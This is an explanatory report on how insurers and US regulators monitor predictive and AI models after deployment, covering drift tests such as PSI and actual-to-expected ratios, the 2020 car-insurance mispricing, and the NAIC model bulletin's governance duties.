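# Monitoring AI After Deployment in Insurance: Duties, Evidence and Lessons for General-Purpose Agents

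## How insurers use models and what can go wrong after launch

Insurers have to estimate what a customer's claims will cost, because they set the price before any losses occur. Most large insurers now do this with a predictive model, a formula fitted to past data that estimates something about a new case, such as the claims a driver will make next year. They use similar models to choose whom to advertise to, whom to accept and which claims to investigate. Monitoring after deployment means checking such a model once it is used on real customers. Tests before launch can't replace this, because customers, costs and software keep changing.

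The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators write common standards, has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. Its overview page *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in April 2026, reports that 92% of health insurers, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it. The share already using AI is smaller in life insurance, where the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* (2023) counted 76 companies, or 47% of those that answered. The surveys also defined AI differently. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) that the car and home surveys left out generalized linear models, which the life and health surveys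 counted. Those are the standard pricing models in car and home insurance, so the figures for both lines probably understate how many insurers rely on predictive models.

### One customer, from advertisement to claim

The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a draft questionnaire for examining insurers' AI, distinguishes three levels of model involvement in decisions. In "automation", the model decides without human intervention. In "augmentation", it suggests an answer to a person who decides. In "support", it gives a person information without suggesting an answer.

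Dana, an invented customer, is 24, lives in a city and drives little. Before she considers changing insurer, a marketing model scores how likely people are to buy, and the advertising system shows her an offer. The choice is left to the model, with no employee review, but it only affects who sees an advertisement.

When Dana fills in an online quote form, software checks her answers against outside data and returns a provisional price. The NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance Policies* (2025), testimony to New York legislators, lists this kind of automated verification among the uses in underwriting and pricing. The model may only inform at this step, so if her address doesn't match a public record, the website prompts her to enter it again.

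Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a driver and, if so, in which of the insurance group's companies or price tiers. For an ordinary driver, a model can make that decision in seconds. If the driver's record is unusual, the system can refer the case to a human underwriter, who decides with the model's recommendation in hand.

Her price comes from the pricing model, which in car insurance is usually a generalized linear model (GLM). In a GLM each rating factor adds to or multiplies the predicted cost. The usual multiplying version has this form:

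log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes one trait of the customer (under 25 or not, city or not), and each b is a number that the insurer's actuaries estimate from past claims. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so every factor becomes a multiplier. If the base driver has a 5% chance of a claim in a year and the average claim costs $8,000, the expected cost is $400. If the multipliers are 1.5 for drivers under 25, 1.2 for the city and 0.9 for low mileage, Dana's expected cost is $400 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $648. The insurer adds expenses and profit to get the premium, and software applies the table without anyone looking at her case.

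GLMs improve on older methods by estimating the effects of all the factors together. Actuaries used to study one factor at a time. If young drivers cluster in cities, a table of costs by age alone attributes some of the cost of city driving to youth, and adding a second table by area charges young city drivers for it twice. The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a draft white paper for the state officials who check these models, describes this adjustment for overlapping factors as the improvement insurers see in GLMs. It also warns that a GLM treats its data as fully credible however little there is. A multiplier based on 40 owners of a rare sports car therefore looks as reliable in the rate table as one based on 400,000 commuters, and only the standard errors show the difference. The multipliers also stay the same until somebody changes them, because a GLM in use does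 not update itself with new claims.

Eight months later another car hits Dana's. She uploads photographs, and an image model estimates the repair cost. The insurer may let that estimate trigger payment on a small claim, but on a larger one it goes to an adjuster as advice. A second model scores the claim for possible fraud, and a third predicts the final settlement so the insurer can set money aside.

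So one insurer can use a model to make decisions while another uses the same kind of model for advice. The life insurance survey asked companies to classify each model they named, which gives some idea of how common each use is. The counts below are of models, not companies.

| Task in life insurance, 2023 | Decides | Advises | Informs | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 |
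| Assigning a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Non-automated approval or denial | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Actuaries mostly use models that set general assumptions as advice, while models that sort individual applicants mostly make the decisions. In the last row, insurers classed 11 models as working without human intervention, even though the category is for decisions that people make. Perhaps they meant that the model runs by itself and a person decides afterwards. Either way, a regulator can't tell from the label how much weight that person gives to the output.

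In health insurance, the split is between approving and denying prior authorization, the insurer's permission before a treatment. Fifty-two companies told Humphreys and colleagues in other states that AI had a role in approvals for individual plans, while nine reported a role in denials.

### Four kinds of failure after launch

All the examples here are invented.

Model drift is loss of accuracy over time because the cases a model handles, or how those cases relate to outcomes, have changed. Suppose an insurer fitted its repair-cost model to claims from 2021 to 2023. Carmakers have since put sensors into more bumpers, so damage from a minor parking collision that used to cost $900 to repair now costs $2,400. The model still predicts $900, and the insurer loses money on every such claim until someone compares predictions with bills. The mix of customers can also change, for instance when the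 insurer joins a price-comparison website and attracts kinds of drivers its old data barely covered. In the health survey, 63 companies said they test for drift and 25 said they don't.

A model can also stay accurate on average while producing unequal outcomes between groups. Suppose a fraud model marks claims with handwritten invoices for investigation. In one immigrant neighbourhood, most people use small garages that write invoices by hand, so they wait six weeks for payment while other customers wait five days. The model has no field for ethnicity, and its hit rate across the whole company looks fine. The insurer may not notice the problem until the model is in use, because it had few customers in that neighbourhood when it built the model. Insurers may lawfully treat people differently for many reasons connected with risk, so whether this is unfair discrimination, meaning a difference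 in treatment that insurance law forbids, depends on the statute.

An insurer can find such a gap only if it knows or estimates which group each member belongs to. Of the health insurers surveyed, 63 said they test outcomes for bias, but only 32 use statistical methods to infer characteristics such as race. Some of the others may already have this information in members' records.

Problems can also come from how people use a model's output. Suppose a home insurer gives its adjusters a model that suggests settlements for water damage. Adjusters may choose a different figure, but they must justify it in writing each time, and managers count how often they do. Within six months, 97% of settlements match the suggestion to the dollar. The model is officially advisory, but in practice it determines almost every settlement. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, because its formula hasn't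 changed.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, spoke to state regulators about human oversight in August 2026. According to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), he said the answer he hears most consistently to questions about governance is that there is a human in the loop. He wanted to know whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question a result, and whether the company can produce a case in which a reviewer did so. That seems the right test, and an insurer could fail it while fully complying with its own written policy.

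The last kind of failure starts outside the insurer. For example, an insurer might buy a roof-condition score that a vendor calculates from aerial photographs. If the vendor updates its image software and the new version misclassifies tree shadows as missing shingles, the insurer's refusals to renew home policies could double in a wooded county, though the insurer has changed nothing. Unlike most drift, this happens overnight, and the insurer can't fix it by refitting its own formulas. It may not know about the update unless its contract requires the vendor to announce it. Imsirovic also pointed out that many insurers may depend on the same provider, so one weakness would affect all of them at once. In the life survey, third parties had built 28 of the models for automated approval or denial, and insurers had built 24.

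### Who checks, and when

In the United States, the states supervise insurance, each with its own insurance department, statutes and commissioner. The federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance to them to the extent that they regulate it (*Actuaries at Play*, a column in the trade magazine Rough Notes). The chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts texts that their jurisdictions can adopt. The NAIC has no power over insurers. Its members approved a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, which NAIC (2023) described as a guiding document and "not a model law or regulation".

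National authorities in the European Union, such as BaFin in Germany, license and supervise insurers under shared EU law. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issues guidelines and tries to keep national practice consistent, but it does not normally supervise individual insurers. Imsirovic described EIOPA's recent work on AI as risk-based and proportionate, much like the NAIC's.

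American regulators review models on two very different occasions, one of which is the rate filing. Before or around the time an insurer starts charging new prices, it sends the state its rating plan and the evidence behind it. The reviewer asks whether the rates are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. According to the white paper, that means checking that each input is related to expected losses or expenses, that no input is a characteristic the state prohibits, and that the insurer can explain large premium changes to the people who will pay them. Time is short because some states must respond within a fixed period, often 30 days.

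A state can ask the NAIC's staff for a technical review of the model. Under a draft manual for those reviewers (NAIC, 2025), they don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they don't separately analyze disparate impact, which is when a seemingly neutral factor harms a protected group more than others. If the state doesn't do that analysis itself, the filing can go through without it.

The other occasion is the market conduct examination, an inspection of how an insurer has treated its customers. Examiners come after the fact and can ask for claim files, complaints and records of what the company did when something went wrong. This difference matters for all four failures above, because a filing describes a model on one date, using past data, before any adjuster has grown used to it and before the vendor's next update. Filings also cover prices, and the fraud score and the settlement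 model do not set rates, so a rate reviewer would ordinarily never see them. A regulator may first see either one in an examination, long after it began to affect claims.

Insurers have to monitor their own models, and the template for doing so came from banking. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another federal bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. According to Domino Data Lab, a software vendor, validation under SR 11-7 consists of a review of the model's design, ongoing monitoring, and a comparison of outputs with real results. The guidance was written for banks, but according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026), insurers built their own frameworks on it because it was the most concrete document available.

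Regulators have since withdrawn it, and on April 17, 2026 the bank agencies issued a replacement, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, objective experts should still critically analyse models from development through to ongoing monitoring. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that failure to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. It also excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools), because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. The agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of them. An insurer could therefore use the bank guidance to monitor a pricing model, but it can't simply do the same for an AI agent.

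Three questions help in judging any duty to monitor, whoever imposes it:

- What must the insurer watch? If the duty covers only accuracy, the fraud model with the handwritten invoices passes.
- Who sees the result? A chart that stays with the team that built the model has a different effect from one that goes to the board, the regulator or the customer.
- What must happen when the result is bad? Imsirovic told the regulators that after a model drifts he would look for a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or added human review, and that "a dashboard that never changes anything is weak evidence".

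## Drift testing worked through: car insurance pricing after driving collapsed in 2020

In spring 2020, the pricing models of almost every American car insurer drifted at once. Shutdowns in March took commuters off the road, but the models were built on earlier years and still predicted an ordinary number of accidents, so prices were too high. By 2022 prices were too low, and insurers were losing billions of dollars. Because the error favoured insurers first and customers later, the episode gives some evidence on whether insurers act faster when their own money is at stake.

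### Refunds, then losses

Americans drove 11% fewer miles in 2020 than in 2019, and police-reported crashes fell by 22%, according to the federal road safety agency NHTSA. Richardson and Hartman (2022), in *Examining Auto Loss Trends through the COVID Pandemic*, plotted quarterly industry data from 2016 to 2021. Claim frequency, the number of claims per insured car per year, also dropped in the second quarter of 2020 for essentially every type of cover.

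Insurers began giving money back within weeks. State Farm announced on April 9 that it would take up to 25% off premiums for March 20 to May 31, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Auto insurers' refund responses during the first COVID-19 wave* (2020). American car, property and business insurers returned nearly $13 billion over the year, mostly in the first six months, and the most common refund was 15% of premium, according to an AM Best analysis reported by Insurance Journal (2021). The NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2023) puts the amount for car insurers at about $14 billion.

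Then traffic picked up, and each claim became more expensive. Supply shortages raised the prices of new and used cars. The average collision claim reached a record $5,743 in the first quarter of 2022, up 36.5% in two years, according to Insurance Journal's *Bad Driving, Inflation Among Factors Pushing Increase In Auto Loss Ratios* (2022).

Insurers' losses are usually measured by the combined ratio, which is claims plus expenses as a percentage of premium. Above 100%, an insurer loses money on its policies before investment income. S&P Global (2023) calculated a ratio of 111.8% for private car insurance in 2022, the worst in its 27 years of data, and the NAIC put the loss at $26.5 billion. The NAIC's report also breaks the ratio down by liability cover, which pays for harm to others, and physical damage cover, which pays for the customer's own car.

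| Combined ratio | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | 100.4% | 101.6% | 94.8% | 99.8% | 110.6% |
| Physical damage | 93.6% | 94.6% | 89.2% | 103.9% | 113.3% |

### Different customers or a different link

*Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) introduces to insurance the machine learning terms for the two causes of model drift. In "virtual drift", the mix of customers changes, but a customer with given traits is as risky as before. In "real concept drift", the link between traits and claims changes.

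In spring 2020, the main change was in the link between customers' recorded details and their accidents. A 24-year-old city driver with a small car looked the same in the insurer's records in April as in February, but she was probably having fewer accidents. How much of this counts as a change in the link depends on what the insurer records. If it tracked miles through a device in the car, part of the change would appear as a shift in the mix of customers, with more in the low-mileage band.

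Even a model with perfect mileage data would have predicted too many crashes and too few deaths in 2020. Crashes fell by 22% and miles by 11%, so crashes per mile fell by about 12%. Deaths per mile rose by 21% that year, according to NHTSA.

An insurer can see a change in its mix of customers on the day they apply, but it can learn only from claims that the link between customers' characteristics and their claims has changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, summarises the literature as finding that this second kind of change, real drift, cannot be detected from inputs alone and typically requires outcomes. Even with outcomes, a model may fit poorly. Richardson and Hartman's model included miles driven and had coefficients that could move over time, but it still failed to reproduce the sharp dip of 2020 in some types of claim.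 They suggest that the inputs may lag slightly or that a predictor is missing.

### The population stability index

Lenders developed the common test for a change in mix, because they have to wait a year or so to find out who defaults. The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of customers in each band today with the share when the insurer built the model:

PSI = sum over bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

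Suppose an insurer's customers once fell evenly into four age bands, and a price-comparison website has since brought in many young drivers.

| Age band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| 30 to 44 | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 45 to 59 | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
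| 60 and over | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to about 0.23. Every product is positive or zero, so bands that grow can't cancel bands that shrink. The oldest band contributes most, because a fall from 25% to 10% is a larger proportional change than a rise from 25% to 40%. If a band empties, the formula gives infinity, so analysts have to merge bands before using it.

A PSI below 0.10 is usually read as no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 as a small change, and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. The example therefore counts as a small change, although the share of drivers under 30 has grown by more than half. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) attribute these cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote a text on credit scoring, and find such rules of thumb hard to justify statistically. In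 *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) notes that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

The cut-offs ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of new customers roughly follows a chi-square distribution. With four bands and 60 new customers, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.10 about one time in nine. With 100,000 customers, chance almost never pushes it above 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.05 would reflect a real shift even though it is below the usual 0.10 cut-off. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports the same pattern for banks, with too many calls to rebuild models in small samples and too few in large ones.

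Ordinary significance tests have the opposite weakness in large samples, where they flag shifts too small to matter to a pricing actuary. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the share is unchanged, with a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 670 tries.

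PSI doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose the four age bands have 12, 8, 6 and 6 claims a year per 100 drivers, and the model predicts all four correctly. The shift above raises the average from 8 to 9 claims, but premiums rise with it, so the insurer has nothing to fix. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) describes a real case in which the inputs to sales forecasts drifted while the accuracy of the forecasts stayed very stable. By contrast, an insurer that tracked age, address and vehicle in April 2020 would probably have seen a PSI near zero while its pricing model was badly wrong.

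### Actual claims against expected claims

The actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) measures accuracy. If a model predicted 1,000 claims and 1,150 occurred, the ratio is 1.15. If it predicted 40 claims for a small group and 46 occurred, the ratio is also 1.15, but the group is too small for the insurer to learn much from it.

The reason is random variation. If claims occur independently, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Dividing the gap by that standard deviation gives

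z = (actual claims − expected claims) / √(expected claims)

For the large portfolio, z is 150 / 31.6, or about 4.7, and chance would produce a gap at least that large a few times in a million. For the small group, z is 6 / 6.3, or about 0.95, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. Claims are not fully independent, because one hailstorm or pile-up can cause many of them, so real claim counts vary more than the calculation assumes and an insurer should treat these z values as upper limits.

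An insurer can turn the calculation round and ask how many claims it needs. Suppose it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which corresponds to a z of 1.96 in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of catching a true error of 15%. That chance is the test's statistical power, and 80% adds another 0.84 to the requirement:

expected claims needed ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.15)² ≈ 350

The French car insurance data that Brauer and colleagues use has about 7.4 claims per 100 cars a year, so 350 claims would take roughly 4,800 cars insured for a year. To catch a 5% error, the insurer would need about 3,100 expected claims. Testing claim costs instead of claim counts requires more claims, because the size of each claim also varies. The requirement doubles when the standard deviation of claim size equals the average.

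A group with 40 expected claims a year would take almost nine years to reach 350, and by then the cars, the prices and probably the model would have changed. If the insurer tests the group after one year, it has about a one-in-six chance of detecting a 15% error. Tests for racial disparities have the same problem when the groups are small.

The error in 2020 far exceeded these thresholds. If an insurer's claims fell as much as police-reported crashes did, it received 780 claims where it expected 1,000, which gives a ratio of 0.78 and a z-score of −7. A company that normally handles 1,000 claims a week could have detected this within days, though it would have had to allow for claims that customers had not yet reported.

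Fixed alert limits have the same problem as PSI's cut-offs. Burning Cost's *your pricing model is drifting* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, describes it as standard practice to investigate when a quarter's ratio falls outside 0.90 to 1.10, and to act when it stays outside 0.85 to 1.15 for two or more quarters. With 1,000 expected claims a quarter, the ratio almost never falls outside the first range by chance, but with 40 it does so in nearly half of all quarters.

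A single ratio for total cost can also hide errors that cancel each other. Burning Cost gives the example of a model that predicts about 10% too few claims but overestimates the cost of each by about 10%, so the total comes out about right. Something similar may have happened across coverages in 2021. Liability cover had a better combined ratio that year than before the pandemic, while physical damage cover was already making a loss. An insurer that watched physical damage separately had up to a year more warning than one that watched liability.

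### Calibration by band and ranking

Errors can also cancel out between customers. Suppose an insurer sorts its customers by predicted cost into four bands, each with 500 expected claims. The actual claims, from the lowest-cost band to the highest, are 600, 520, 480 and 400. The overall ratio of actual to expected claims is exactly 1.00, but the insurer undercharges customers in the lowest band and overcharges those in the highest. The differences in these two bands are too large to put down to chance, with z values of about 4.5 and -4.5.

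A model is calibrated when the average claim cost among customers with a given prediction equals that prediction. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, calls these price groups self-financing, with no systematic transfer between them. He insists on weighting policies by the time they were in force. A customer who crashes in the second month, scraps the car and cancels has one claim in a sixth of a year, which is an annual rate of six. An average that gives this policy the same weight as a full year's policy overstates the claim rate.

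How well a model ranks customers by risk is a separate property, which statisticians call discrimination (unrelated to the legal term). The Gini coefficient measures it. An analyst sorts customers from highest predicted cost to lowest and plots the share of all claims that come from the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the model ranks at random, the plot is a diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the model's curve and that line, divided by the area a perfect ranking would give, so it is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Car insurance models score low because accidents are largely luck. Even the true formula behind the simulated French data of Brauer and colleagues scored only 0.29.

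They simulated the claims so that they would know the true formula behind them. They fitted a GLM that lacked some of the formula's terms, changed the formula in controlled ways, and tested the old model on 67,801 policies.

- Raising the true claim rate by 10% for everyone left the ranking intact, and the Gini test found nothing (p = 0.72). The calibration test caught it (p = 0.004).
- Raising the rate progressively with age above 30 disturbed the ranking. In the mildest version, a 60-year-old's true rate rose by 15%, and the Gini test missed it at the 5% level (p = 0.20). In the most severe version the rise was 40%, and the test caught it (p = 0.016).

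So an insurer needs both tests. A Gini test would have missed the part of the 2020 drop that affected all drivers equally, but it might have caught a change in relative risk between office workers, who could stay at home, and nurses.

Brauer and colleagues also show how data handling can look like drift. They split policy records into shorter periods, a routine step in insurers' databases. The GLM's coefficients stayed the same, but its Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277 because the split had changed the perfect ranking used for comparison. An analyst who compared this year's split records with last year's whole ones might wrongly report that the model had got worse.

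### Late claims and false alarms

Claims arrive late and take time to settle. Burning Cost puts the delay at 12 to 18 months and warns that recent periods therefore look better than they are. Suppose an insurer expected 1,000 claims for a quarter and customers have reported 920, a ratio of 0.92. If only 80% of claims had arrived by this stage in the past, scaling up gives a final number of about 1,150, a ratio of 1.15. The insurer can use this estimate or wait for the remaining claims. The estimate assumes that people still report claims at the old pace, which is doubtful in a lockdown.

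Building the model adds further delay. In the annual cycle that Brauer and colleagues describe, staff use claims from 2020 to 2023 to develop a model in 2024, then use it to set prices for 2025. On the same timetable, the model for 2022 would use claims from 2017 to 2020. A quarter of its data would come from a year when the roads were unusually empty, and none from the period when repair costs surged. Unless actuaries corrected for both by hand, an insurer that followed this procedure perfectly would have set its 2022 prices too low.

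Frequent testing shortens the delay in detecting drift but produces more false alarms. An insurer that tests 30 rating factors every month at the 5% level runs 360 tests a year and should expect 18 alarms even if nothing has changed. Repeated tests on the same accumulating data are less independent but still raise the false-alarm rate. In a simulation with medical risk models, *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 21% from ten tests at the 5% level and 3% from ten tests at the 0.5% level.

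That remedy reduces the test's power. At the 0.5% level, 350 claims give only about a 50% chance of catching a 15% error, down from 80%. Brauer and colleagues instead suggest a level of 32% or even higher for their annual ranking test, because a false alarm leads to a review while a missed problem leaves a bad model setting prices. Both positions are reasonable if the insurer uses a loose threshold to decide when an analyst should look at the data and a strict one to decide when to change customers' prices.

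Other methods suit continuous checking. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts an industrial quality control chart that adds up evidence after each outcome until the total crosses a limit. The user must first specify what kind of miscalibration to look for. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that can run with no fixed end, and checking it repeatedly doesn't by itself increase false alarms. However, it also triggers when calibration improves, and it has little sensitivity at first, which would be a weakness just after a vendor's update.

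### Recalibrate, restrict or retire

If the ranking holds and every band is off by the same proportion, the insurer can recalibrate. In a GLM this means changing b₀, the constant that scales every premium. If claims rise 10%, the insurer adds ln(1.10), or 0.095, to b₀ and leaves the multipliers unchanged. If particular bands are off, or the ranking has deteriorated, Brauer and colleagues call for a fuller update. Insurers are reluctant to refit because the factors overlap, so fresh data can move many multipliers at once and make some customers' premiums jump for reasons no one can explain to them.

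The 2020 refunds worked like a temporary recalibration. A flat 15% credit lowered prices overall but kept the relative differences between customers, so an office worker whose car stayed parked got the same percentage as a nurse who drove to every shift. This was a sensible quick fix for a change that looked temporary, since a permanent cut in base rates would have made the losses of 2022 worse.

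An insurer can also restrict a model, for instance by withdrawing it from one type of car or sending large price changes to an underwriter. Or it can retire the model and go back to an older rating plan while staff build a replacement. It should choose the triggers for each response before anyone has a stake in the answer. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of lending models, derives its alarm levels from the history of a model that nobody updates. The calibration alarm sounds when the error is higher than it was in about 80% of past periods.

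### Did losing money make insurers quick?

The record from 2020 to 2023 is good evidence that insurers soon notice mispricing, but much weaker evidence that they correct it quickly. This weakens the common assumption that insurers need little outside supervision of pricing accuracy because mispricing loses them money.

The pricing error in 2020 favoured insurers, and their April refunds show that they noticed it almost at once. It was also visible in their accounts. GEICO's pre-tax earnings rose from $393 million in the second quarter of 2019 to $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2020, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2020), a consumer group. Yet most refunds covered only two or three months, while crashes stayed below normal for longer.

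How much insurers kept is disputed. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) estimated that drivers overpaid by $42.1 billion in 2020 and that insurers returned less than a third of it. The $42.1 billion is a $33.6 billion fall in claims, scaled up on the assumption that salaries, rent and profit should have shrunk in the same proportion, which insurers would contest. Insurers returned about 39% of the fall in claims alone.

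Regulators did little to close the gap. The Consumer Federation of America (2020) noted in December 2020 that only California, Michigan, New Jersey and New Mexico had issued bulletins requiring relief, and that only California had extended the requirement beyond June. California ordered further refunds in March 2021, a year after driving collapsed. The debate resumed at the NAIC's fall 2021 meeting, and Ross (2021) reported that some states, like the consumer groups, said insurers had returned too little.

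Correction was also slow when the error turned against insurers. The average cost of a car claim rose by 11% in 2021 and 16% in 2022, or about 29% over the two years, according to Insurance Journal's *Higher Auto Claims, More Frequent Accidents Continue to Outpace Premium Hikes* (2023). The NAIC found that liability premiums grew by only 4.8% in 2022, and its *2023 annual property and casualty insurance industries analysis report* (2024) describes only a modest improvement in car insurance the following year. These are industry averages, and some companies surely reacted faster than others. The losses also do not prove that anyone failed to notice the error, since a price increase may have to pass state review and then reaches each customer only at renewal.

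Even so, an error that cost insurers $26.5 billion in one year, in the line of business where they have the most data, took more than two years to correct. Insurers will probably not be faster to correct an error that costs them nothing. The overcharge of 2020 was enormous, affected nearly everyone and was obvious from the empty roads, yet customers got back less than half of what insurers saved on claims. If a model overcharges a group with 40 expected claims a year by 15%, the insurer's profit rises slightly and a yearly test will probably miss the error.

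Competition may help with overpricing, because a rival can offer overcharged drivers a better deal and the insurer may notice them leaving. It does much less for a customer whose claim is already in dispute. The ratio of actual to expected claims also doesn't reveal some errors. An insurer has no claims record for an applicant it wrongly refuses, and wrongly denying a claim makes its results look better. To find such errors, an insurer has to collect evidence for that purpose, for instance by having staff decide a random sample of refused cases afresh without seeing the model's output.

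## The NAIC model bulletin: what US insurers are expected to do

An insurer collects evidence of cases it wrongly refused only if it chooses to or is required to. In about half the states, the closest thing to such a requirement is the model bulletin on AI that NAIC members approved in December 2023.

A model bulletin is a template that takes effect in a state only when the state's insurance commissioner issues a version with the state's own statutes filled in. The duties described here come from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's version, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), which Commissioner Nathan Houdek issued on March 18, 2025.

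### Legal standing

The bulletin creates no new offences. Hilton (2023), in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*, quotes Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's commissioner and chair of the committee that drafted it, calling it "an interpretive bulletin". Wisconsin's version relies on laws that already applied to insurers:

- The unfair trade practices statute bans unfair or deceptive conduct.
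- The claims settlement rule sets standards for investigating and deciding claims.
- The rating law forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, however the insurer calculated them.
- The corporate governance disclosure law requires insurers to report on their governance, which includes how managers supervise AI.

Another chapter gives the commissioner power to examine insurers. An insurer can comply with all of these laws without following the bulletin, and the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance accepts "alternative means" of showing compliance. An insurer with extensive AI policies would still break the law if it charged an unlawful price.

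The bulletin defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, influence decisions. An ordinary generalized linear model therefore appears to qualify. The definition also includes systems that only support a decision, so it covers fraud scores and settlement models, which rate filings leave out.

The bulletin defines harm narrowly. It says insurers should reduce the risk of an "adverse consumer outcome", which means a decision that hurts a consumer and also violates a standard the commissioner enforces. If a model overcharges a small group by 15%, the overcharge counts as an adverse outcome only when the rating law or another statute forbids it.

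### What applies after launch

Wisconsin expects every licensed insurer to maintain an AIS Program, a written programme of controls over its AI systems. The programme should cover each system from design to retirement, including ongoing monitoring and updates. How strict the controls are depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk to consumers. The insurer should consider the kind of decision, the harm a wrong one could do, how far people take part in the final decision, how well it can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside data and models. A score used to choose who sees an advertisement needs only light checks, while one used to refuse applicants needs more.

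Senior managers are responsible for the programme and accountable to the board or one of its committees. The regulators' July 2023 draft would have required the board or a committee to adopt the programme itself. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, objected in a comment letter published by NAIC (2023) that board approval would slow down an area that changes fast. Regulators removed the requirement in an October redraft, which NAIC (2023) released with the changes marked, but they made other parts stricter. Insurers were now "expected" to have an AIS Program, where the July draft had only "encouraged" them to have one. Regulators also added "inaccurate" to the kinds of decision that existing standards rule out, and they defined model drift.

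The insurer should keep an inventory that describes each model in use. It should also validate its models and retest them "as necessary". One method Wisconsin suggests is to compare a model's performance on data not used to develop it with its performance after launch. If the Gini coefficient was 0.28 on the earlier data and is 0.22 on the first year's policies, either the customers have changed or the developers were too optimistic. Another method is to compare the model's results with expert review, which can work where claims data can't be used, for instance on refused applicants.

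The bulletin lists drift among possible assessments, alongside robustness, reproducibility and several others. Wisconsin defines drift in terms of a model's performance, so a population stability index, which measures changes in a variable's distribution, shouldn't be enough on its own, though nothing in the text rules out an insurer relying on one alone.

Data controls cover how current the data is, its quality, its lineage (where it came from and how it was changed), its suitability and any bias in it. The programme should also include internal audit and rules for keeping data and records, though Wisconsin does not specify how many years to keep them. All of this also applies to models the insurer buys from vendors.

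### The examiner's list and an example file

Most of these records reach the regulator only on request. In an investigation or market conduct examination, an insurer can expect questions about any model and its outcomes, and the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance lists documents its examiners may ask for:

- the written AIS Program, evidence that the insurer adopted it, and any AI systems it leaves out
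- evidence that the programme operates, such as committee records, training materials and audits
- the inventory of models that make or support decisions affecting consumers
- for a model under examination, its data sources, the measurements and thresholds the insurer uses, and evidence that staff followed company policy
- results of validation, testing and auditing, including the evaluation of drift
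- for outside models, the contracts and the insurer's checks on the vendor

These records make up the governance file. The example below is for an invented model that accepts, refers or refuses online applications for car insurance. It refuses about 500 a month.

| Part of the file | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory | Version 3, in use since January 2025. Decides alone, except in cases it refers to an underwriter |
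| Risk rating | High, because a wrongly refused driver may pay more elsewhere or go uninsured |
| People | The chief underwriting officer owns the model. The head of model risk can suspend refusals without her consent |
| Data | Application form, state driving records, a vendor's accident histories |
| Validation | Gini coefficient of 0.28 on data unseen in development |
| Accuracy, second quarter 2026 | 1,040 claims from accepted drivers against 1,000 expected, a ratio of 1.04. Limits 0.90 to 1.10. No action |
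| Refusals, May 2026 | Underwriters decided 200 refused cases afresh without seeing the score and would have accepted 18, or 9%. Limit 5% |
| Incident | Since an update on March 3, the vendor's data had counted accidents that were the other driver's fault |
| Response | Suspended refusals on June 12, corrected the data, reviewed 1,650 past refusals and offered cover to 141 people |
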